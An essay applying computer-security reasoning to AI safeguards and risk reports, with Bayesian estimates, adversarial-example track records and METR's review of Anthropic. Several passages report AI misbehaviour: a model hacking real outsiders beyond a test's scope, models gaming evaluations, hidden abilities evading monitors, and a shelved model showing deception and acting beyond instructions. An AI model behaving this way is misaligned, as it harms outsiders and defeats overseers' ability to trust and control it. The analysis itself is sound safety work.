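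### From broken ciphers to AI

The best-known version of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who has long warned that advanced AI could end humanity. In 2017 he wrote two fictional dialogues in which Coral, a security professional, explains her field to Amber, a philanthropist. Put in steps, the argument runs:

1. A designer's confidence is weak evidence that a system will withstand a deliberate search for its flaws.
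2. Much better evidence comes from capable people trying hard to break the system and failing.
3. AI safeguards will face such a search, either from people who want to misuse a model or from the model itself.
4. Many AI safeguards have not been seriously attacked.
5. People should therefore trust these safeguards less than their designers do.

The second step owes more to cryptographers than to Yudkowsky, who treats outside review as the easy part of security.

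MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* supports the first step with arithmetic. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, a random input causes trouble about once in 10²³⁰⁰ tries, so even at a billion inputs a second nobody would ever see a failure by accident. Someone who understands the program may still be able to construct an input that triggers one. WEP's checksum had this weakness, since it caught nearly every random error but failed to catch carefully made forgeries.

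Coral's main advice is to rely on fewer assumptions. A programmer worried about thieves might encrypt the file of users' passwords and hide the key, but it is better to store only hashes of the passwords, because then much less depends on keeping the file hidden. Yudkowsky applies the same idea to an AI system that might improve itself overnight. He would have the system pause for approval after a set amount of improvement, so that nobody has to guess how fast it could improve.

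The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, deals with new kinds of system, for which designers have no established practices to look up. Coral measures a project's prospects in odds. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, improving them fivefold still leaves them at 200,000 to 1. The same improvement would raise a 15% chance to 47%. Yudkowsky made up the million-to-one figure for a badly run drone company, so it isn't evidence of the odds AI projects start with.

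### Is anyone searching for the flaws?

The third step is plainly true for safeguards against misuse. People who want a model's help with a crime can try as often as they like and share whatever works. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that its testers had got past the misuse safeguards of every system they had tried, though some newer systems took much longer.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5%, accepted this in 2023, but he denied that giving a model good values is the same kind of contest. He argued that a security product that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none because attackers adapt to it, while a training method that produces good values 99% of the time should keep doing so because the training algorithm doesn't adapt to defeat it. He also argued that a model doesn't have to withstand every possible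 input. Torture could make almost any decent person behave badly, but people try to avoid being tortured, and Pope thinks a model could similarly learn to avoid situations that would corrupt it.

He grants that a badly misaligned model would itself be an adversary, and he wants developers to avoid creating one. His argument is reassuring only if the training has worked, and developers need tests to find that out. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to game the tests. If a company keeps adjusting a model until it passes, it selects for models that pass, whether or not they have good values. This amounts to a search for flaws in the test, even though nobody intends it. Coral makes the same point when she says that the selection matters more than the enemy.

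Some direct evidence about models also exists. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards against hacking were off, so the incident did not test those safeguards. Exceeding the limits of a task is also very different from plotting against one's developers.

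For now, the worry that a model might act as an adversary is mainly about future models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher posting as evhub (2025) considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones.

### Does experience with ciphers transfer?

Pope also doubts that intuitions from computer security are much use in machine learning. He argues that most fields are not like security and that machine learning has repeatedly surprised people who reasoned from a neighbouring field. For example, classical statistics suggested that very large neural networks would memorise their training examples and do badly on new ones, but they did well, and theorists had to revise their assumptions.

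This is a good reason not to predict a model's behavior from a cipher's, but a weaker reason to ignore how often people have misjudged their own systems. Enigma and WEP shared almost no mathematics, but the people responsible for each noticed real weaknesses and underestimated what an attacker would do with them. AI developers could make the same mistake regardless of how neural networks work.

Some AI safeguards can also fail without any attacker, and ordinary use is a fair test for those failures. If a million typical conversations pass without a failure, the failure rate for such conversations is probably below three in a million, by the usual rule that *n* trials without a failure put the rate below 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence. This calculation assumes that future conversations resemble past ones, so it doesn't apply to attackers, who will deliberately make theirs different.

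Anthropic's record includes an ordinary failure. In August 2026 the company published an assessment of the risks from its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists, notes that the assessment disclosed an eleven-month gap in classifier coverage that the company had not noticed earlier. The gap affected its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. Better routine checks might have caught the gap sooner, without an expert attack.

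The comparison with ciphers is also weak because AI models change so often. AES has been the same since 2001, so every failed attack adds to the evidence that it is secure. AI companies release new models every few months, and a safeguard that held on the last one may not hold on the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the current ones, but it also lists as a limitation the possibility that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

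### What are ten failed attacks worth?

Suppose someone thinks a safeguard has an even chance of being sound. If it is flawed, each serious attempt to break it has a 10% chance of exposing the flaw, and a sound one always survives. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is sound after *n* independent failed attempts is

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ)

Suppose a safeguard has a 0.5 probability of being sound, and each independent attempt has a 0.1 probability of breaking it if it is unsound. An unsound safeguard would survive ten attempts with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349, so surviving them raises the probability that it is sound to 0.74. With no attempts, the probability stays at 0.5. A lack of attacks doesn't make a safeguard worse, but it gives no reason to raise the initial estimate.

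Real attempts are rarely independent, because testers read the same papers and use the same tools. Suppose that 80% of possible flaws are of a kind these testers would never find, and that each attempt has a 50% chance of finding any other flaw. A single attempt still has a 10% chance of success overall, but repeating it soon stops helping:

| Failed attempts | Probability of soundness, independent attempts | Probability of soundness, shared methods |
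|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 28 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 100 | Over 0.99 | 0.56 |

SIKE's reviewers, most of whom studied the same search problem, were closer to the right-hand column.

Failed attacks are also weaker evidence that a safeguard is secure if later attackers are more capable. After ten independent attempts to break a safeguard have failed, there is still a 26% chance that it is flawed. Ten more attempts by equally skilled people would have a 17% chance of breaking it. If the new attackers each had a 50% chance of finding a flaw when one exists, that would rise to almost 26%. They might also find kinds of flaw that the first group could not have found, as an AI model did with HAWK. An AI safeguard may have to withstand later models much more capable than anyone who tested it.

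### Where should the estimate start?

The 50% starting probability in this example was arbitrary. Famous failures in cryptography can't provide a better one, because a list of them leaves out the systems that held up. Entries in NIST's contests give a fairer starting point. About 30% of the entries NIST eliminated early have a known practical break. Someone who started from a 70% chance of soundness would reach 87% after ten independent failed attacks.

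Comparison with these systems may be too favourable to an AI safeguard, because their designers could draw on decades of published cryptanalysis. Machine learning has its own, smaller record of such failures, from programs that recognise images.

In 2013 researchers reported that they could make an image classifier mislabel a picture with changes too slight for a person to notice. Other researchers proposed many defences, and a few specialists began to test them. Nicholas Carlini worked on several of these evaluations. He did two with David Wagner, who had earlier helped to break Netscape's random number generator, A5/1 and WEP. Anish Athalye joined them for the second, and Florian Tramèr led a third with Carlini and others.

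| Evaluation | Defences examined | Defeated wholly or partly |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 | 10 |
| Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018 | 9 | 7 |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | 13 |

The total of 30 out of 32 exaggerates the failure rate, because Tramèr's team chose its thirteen defences partly to teach other researchers how to test. The 2018 group is a better sample because it covered the defences at one leading conference that claimed to withstand a fully informed attacker but offered no mathematical proof. Researchers had broken seven of those nine before the conference met. If two in nine designs (22%) are sound, and each attack has a 10% chance of breaking an unsound one, a design that survives ten independent attacks still has only a 45% chance of being sound.

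The thirteen defences of 2020 also show the limits of self-testing. Their designers had tried to attack each one with methods suited to it, as earlier critics had recommended, and still missed the flaws. The same year, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein ran a standard set of attacks on more than 50 published models. All but one did worse than their designers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

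One method that held up came with a more modest claim. Aleksander Madry and his colleagues trained their program on altered images and reported that it recognised about 46% of the altered photographs in a common test. Croce and Hein's stronger attacks reduced this to 44%, so the method gave real protection but failed on more than half of the pictures.

These researchers usually gave the attacker full knowledge of the program, which outsiders do not have for most commercial models. The record also concerns attackers who choose the input, so it provides little evidence about whether training gives a model good values. But it is the closest comparison available for a new safeguard against deliberate misuse, and it suggests initially putting the chance that the designers' claims will survive expert attack below 50%.

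### METR's review of Anthropic

No comparable record exists for alignment. The closest thing to an outside test of a company's claims is a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, of part of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk was probably low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was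 weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement, because a system that is safe only because its attacker is weak stays safe only until the attacker improves. A 56-bit DES key kept out ordinary criminals in 1977 because they lacked the means to break it, and that protection later disappeared without any change to the cipher. On METR's account, the "low" rating could likewise expire as Anthropic's models become more capable.

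Outsiders can't check all of this evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, so the company has begun to give a METR team the kind of access its own employees have. METR will publish its risk assessments, and buyers of TETRA radios got less than that for most of the system's life. But a few evaluators can't bring as many kinds of knowledge to the problem as an open contest would, and that breadth can matter, since two people with an unusual speciality broke SIKE.

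### Nobody has agreed what counts as a break

Anyone can quickly check that two different files have the same hash, so the result is not open to dispute. Cotra writes that AI companies do not make the structured, standardised claims that would allow a similar check, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Pope argued against the security analogy on related grounds, saying that people who break ciphers become recognised experts because everyone can see that they have succeeded, while alignment has no such clear signal.

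Without an agreed definition of failure, people can describe the same event very differently. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a complaint about a letter Anthropic sent to Congress after its models had hacked outsiders. The letter said the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from that explanation. A critic can just as easily call every foolish answer an alignment failure. Either habit makes it hard to build a record of failed attacks, because nobody can say what would have counted as success.

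Anthropic's report partly solves this by dividing its case into eight claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Coral similarly recommends writing down every factual assumption behind the belief that a system is safe, then asking whether each is true. However, most of Anthropic's eight claims use loose terms such as "unlikely", "low" or "likely to be mitigated", so a single incident could neither prove nor disprove them.

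### Several layers, and the option to wait

AI companies have two advantages that most owners of broken ciphers lacked. The first is that they use several safeguards together. If three layers each miss one attack in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in a thousand gets through. But if there is a 5% chance that a single weakness defeats all three, the overall risk is about 5%, and adding layers with the same weakness will not reduce it.

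Coral gives the example of a password file protected by seven hidden keys. A thief who has found two of them has probably found a way to read the whole disk, so the other five add little. Anthropic's layers of safeguards may be linked in a similar way, because a model with strong hidden abilities could both do well on alignment tests and avoid the monitors. Anthropic is suitably cautious in its report, which describes the remaining safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if severe misalignment ran through a model's behaviour and nobody had noticed.

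The second advantage is that a company can decide not to release a model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

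The makers of WEP equipment could not recall millions of network cards, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from every customer at once. It can't do this if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can keep a copy. Withholding a model also depends on tests that detect the problem, and METR doubted that Anthropic's tests would detect it. Even a successful test does not protect the company's own staff and systems while they work with the model. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company" or after release.
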